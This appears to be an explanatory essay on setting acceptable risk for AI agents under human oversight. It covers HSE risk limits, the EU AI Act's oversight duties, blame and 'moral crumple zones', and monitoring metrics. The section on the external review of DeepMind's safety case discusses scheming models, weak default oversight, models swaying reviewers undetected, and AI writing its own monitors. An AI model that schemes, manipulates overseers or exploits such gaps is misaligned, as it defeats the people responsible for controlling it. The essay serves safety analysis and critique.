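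Suppose we add to HSE's example that the 1 in 100,000 chance of an explosion depends on an operator who misses one warning in ten. If she instead misses 86.4 per cent, as people did in Anthropic's test of dangerous commands, the explosion is 8.6 times as likely. The company should then be willing to spend about £800,000 to prevent it, but could not detect the mistake from the original calculation.

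The missing probability is also hard to estimate from experience. By the 3/n rule, it would take about 15,000 years without an accident to show with 95 per cent confidence that the annual probability of one is below 1 in 5,000.

Averages also hide catastrophic losses. A 1 in 1,000 chance each year that the agent causes a loss of 50 million euros would add 50,000 euros to the expected annual loss, less than half of what the ordinary errors cost. The company could survive 2.5 ordinary errors a year, but perhaps not a single loss of 50 million. HSE observes that comparing only costs and benefits sets no upper limit on risk, although society regards some consequences as too extreme however unlikely they are. A designer should therefore set a limit on the worst loss before calculating any averages, and enforce it with technical barriers such as the cap on batch size.

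Whether a risk is acceptable also depends on who bears it. The limit set by Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) for the public is ten times stricter than its limit for workers, and even a risk that is low on average can fall unfairly on some people. In the late 1990s, the annual risk of death from domestic gas in Britain was about 1 in 1.5 million. HSE still took enforcement action because some landlords avoided the cost of safety checks and put their tenants at greater risk.

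Risk can also fall unevenly on the customers in the database. If there are 100,000 of them, 2.5 errors a year give each an average risk of 1 in 40,000 a year. But if half the errors fall on 200 schools that order by post, each school's risk is 1 in 160 a year. The company cannot consent to this on the schools' behalf, but it can tell them about the risk, ask what they would accept, or exclude their accounts from the agent's work.

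### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) places duties on providers of "high-risk" systems, which include many used in recruitment, credit scoring and education. An agent that tidies customer records would probably not count as high-risk, but its owner could still use the rules as a guide.

Article 9 of the AI Act, as reproduced on the AI Act Explorer website, requires a risk-management process throughout a system's life. The residual risk from each hazard and the overall residual risk must both be "judged to be acceptable". The provider must first eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, then control those it cannot eliminate and provide information and, where appropriate, training. It must also test the system against measures and probabilistic thresholds set beforehand, so it cannot measure a miss rate first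 and then declare that rate acceptable.

Article 9 contains no numerical limit and no test of gross disproportion. The provider is the first to judge whether its own system's remaining risk is acceptable, and a regulator who disagrees cannot cite a figure from the article.

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, disregard or override it, and stop the system. The article does not require anyone to show that overseers catch a given share of errors. In *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, Bauer (2026) points out that a regulator can observe whether a company has assigned and trained someone, but that this is a poor guide to whether the person can really override the system.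 Bauer runs a compliance firm and so has a commercial interest in the subject, but the studies of reviewers described earlier support the point.

A stricter rule applies to remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on a street camera to a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this rule for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if they consider it disproportionate.

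None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. According to Bauer, the new dates are:

- 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including recruitment and credit scoring;
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that the EU safety laws listed in Annex I already regulate.

The amendments leave the wording of Articles 9 and 14 unchanged, but they allow the Commission to limit the duties in those articles, and related duties, for some products if other EU law protects people at least as well. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which.

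Guidance is still incomplete. The Commission must issue guidance on plans for monitoring systems after sale, including a template, by 2 September 2027. It consulted until 23 June 2026 on draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. Bauer reports that, under the draft, a company cannot take a system out of the high-risk class by adding a person who cannot in practice overturn its output.

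### Stating a claim about oversight

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. If it relies on people, it has to include a claim about what they will achieve. "A trained employee reviews every change" is a poor claim because it would be true even if the employee missed every harmful change.

A better claim for the database, using invented test results, would be, "While the agent proposes no more than 10,000 changes a month and cannot delete records, the classifier and one reviewer together miss less than 14 per cent of harmful proposals of the kinds we have listed." The evidence might be a test in which 31 of 300 seeded proposals got past both checks. That is a miss rate of 10.3 per cent, and at 95 per cent confidence the true rate is below 14 per cent. At 14 per cent, the company should expect 3.4 irrecoverable errors a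 year instead of 2.5, and it should check that it would accept the higher number too.

This claim depends on others, for example that the seeded proposals resemble real ones and that staff can undo 90 per cent of the harmful changes. The safety case should state and support each of these. It should also list the reasons for doubting them, which safety engineers call defeaters. One defeater is that the reviewer may recognise seeded proposals and check them more carefully. The company should resolve each defeater or estimate the risk it leaves and explain why that risk is acceptable.

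### The review of Google DeepMind's safety case

In a safety case published in 2025, Google DeepMind argued that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by scheming, that is, by covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. Six outside reviewers spent about four person-months examining the safety case. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) concluded that the safety case's reliance on human oversight was unjustified.

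DeepMind's safety case is based on a comparison with human employees. DeepMind argues that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging the company, so a misaligned AI under similar oversight would need the stealth of a highly skilled human and some awareness of its own situation. DeepMind's tests suggested that Gemini 2.5 Pro had neither. But if oversight is weaker than DeepMind assumed, a model could fail the stealth tests and still cause severe harm.

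Barrett and colleagues give five reasons for doubting the assumption about oversight:

- The safety case does not define "default oversight". It leaves out who reviews the model's work, who can approve or stop an action, how quickly they can intervene, and what tools the model can use.
- Ordinary oversight has failed to prevent severe harm before. In 2012 a faulty software deployment at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted 8.5 million Windows computers.
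- AI systems differ from employees. They work faster, produce more than people can read, and may share a single flaw across many copies. They may also know more than their reviewers about a narrow subject such as computer security.
- Oversight in practice is likely to be weaker than the safety case assumes, because companies save money by reducing it and people check less as their trust grows.
- Overseers are prone to automation bias, alert fatigue, time pressure and manipulation. In DeepMind's own tests, models swayed people's decisions 35 to 56 per cent of the time without detection.

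An AI system may help to write the monitors and logs that people later use to oversee AI, in which case the oversight is no longer independent.

The Knight Capital and CrowdStrike failures show that one bad change can get through ordinary controls and cause enormous damage without any stealth. Both were accidents, so they do not show that a scheming model could find and exploit a similar weakness. They are still a serious problem for the safety case, which supported its assumption with an analogy and gave no worked examples or data.

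Barrett and colleagues could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on deployment or had published it as exploratory research, so it is less clear how much their criticism applies to the company's actual decisions. They judged the safety case by the stricter standard for deployment. They also praised DeepMind for publishing it and presenting its argument clearly.

DeepMind clarified the main claim before the review began and was able to comment on a draft. The main text of the review includes no reply from DeepMind to the criticisms. In the safety case itself, DeepMind acknowledges several of the same weaknesses, including that people may trust an AI more than a colleague, but expects its conclusion to hold in the near future. Barrett and colleagues object that DeepMind neither estimates the risks these weaknesses leave nor explains why those risks are acceptable.

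### Who takes the blame

Human oversight can make a bad system look acceptable. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies and concluded that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect. He argues that the policies therefore legitimise faulty and controversial algorithms. An agency can answer complaints about an algorithm by saying that an official makes the final decision, even if the official rarely notices the algorithm's errors.

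That official may then get the blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares people in this position to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A "moral crumple zone" instead protects the technology and the organisation behind it, at the expense of the nearest human operator. At Three Mile Island, one of her examples, the operators took much of the blame although their instruments had misled them.

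The database reviewer is in a similar position. A company that knows she misses most harmful actions and keeps the arrangement has accepted those errors in advance. If it disciplines her for one of them, it punishes her for a result it had planned for.

Green proposes moving from human oversight to institutional oversight. An agency that wants to use an algorithm would first have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that the planned human oversight works. The agency could go ahead only after the public had reviewed and approved this justification through a democratic process. A private company has no electorate, but it could submit the same evidence to an outside body that includes customers.

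Institutions make errors too. A committee might accept the designer's optimistic estimate of the miss rate, and its approval could then legitimise the system just as a reviewer's click does. Outside review is also slow and expensive, judging by the four person-months spent on one safety case. Green's proposal is still an improvement where nobody has had to produce evidence that oversight works.

There is also a good case for keeping a person who can answer for each decision. A school that has wrongly lost its account needs someone who will listen to facts missing from the database, explain what happened and correct the mistake. Software cannot take responsibility or owe anyone an apology. Keeping such a person is compatible with Green's argument, since he objects to using a human check as a justification without evidence that the check works.

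The person accountable for a decision can be someone other than the one who clicked "approve". At the database company, it should be a manager who can change the reviewer's workload, restrict the agent's permissions and compensate the school. The reviewer should be accountable for what she could reasonably have seen and done in the minute she had.

### What to record and watch

The record should name the person who accepted the risk, the date, and the people who would bear the harm. For the database, it might show that the operations director accepted about 2.5 irrecoverable errors a year, with customers bearing most of the harm. It should also list the measures the company rejected and their cost at the time.

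The company should write down the figures behind the decision, and the findings that would make it reconsider.

| Figure | Accepted value | How to check it | Finding that reopens the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful proposals | 20 a month | Detailed review of a random sample | A lasting rise, or a new kind of harm |
| Miss rate of classifier and reviewer together | About 10 per cent | New seeded tests for each version of the agent | A true rate of 14 per cent or more can no longer be ruled out |
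| Near misses | About 2 a month | Log of harmful changes that staff undid | Five in one month |
| Irrecoverable errors | 2.5 a year | Complaints and audits of old changes | Three in a quarter or six in a year |

A near miss is a harmful change that passed both checks but that staff undid in time. The company should expect about 23 a year, nine times the number of irrecoverable errors, so a change in the rate of near misses will show up sooner. If the accepted figures are right and errors occur independently, there is a 4 per cent chance of five or more near misses in a given month, so an alarm set at five a month would give a false alarm about once every two years. The chance of six or more irrecoverable errors in a year is also about 4 per cent.

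Low error counts are harder to interpret. Even if the accepted rate is right, there is an 8 per cent chance of a year with no irrecoverable errors. Reports may also fall because staff have stopped looking or because customers have left without complaining. The company therefore needs to keep checking a random sample of past changes, even in a year with few reports.

Some events should reopen the decision even if no errors have appeared, including a new version of the agent, a new tool or permission, a heavier workload for the reviewer, and a change to her screen. Barrett and colleagues recommend that developers define such triggers in advance. DeepMind's safety case was meant to cover immediate successors to the model within four months, but it included no measurable sign that it no longer held.

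HSE also expects periodic reviews because knowledge and technology change. If the check the company rejected at 900,000 euros a year becomes available for 90,000, its cost is no longer grossly disproportionate, and the company should adopt it.
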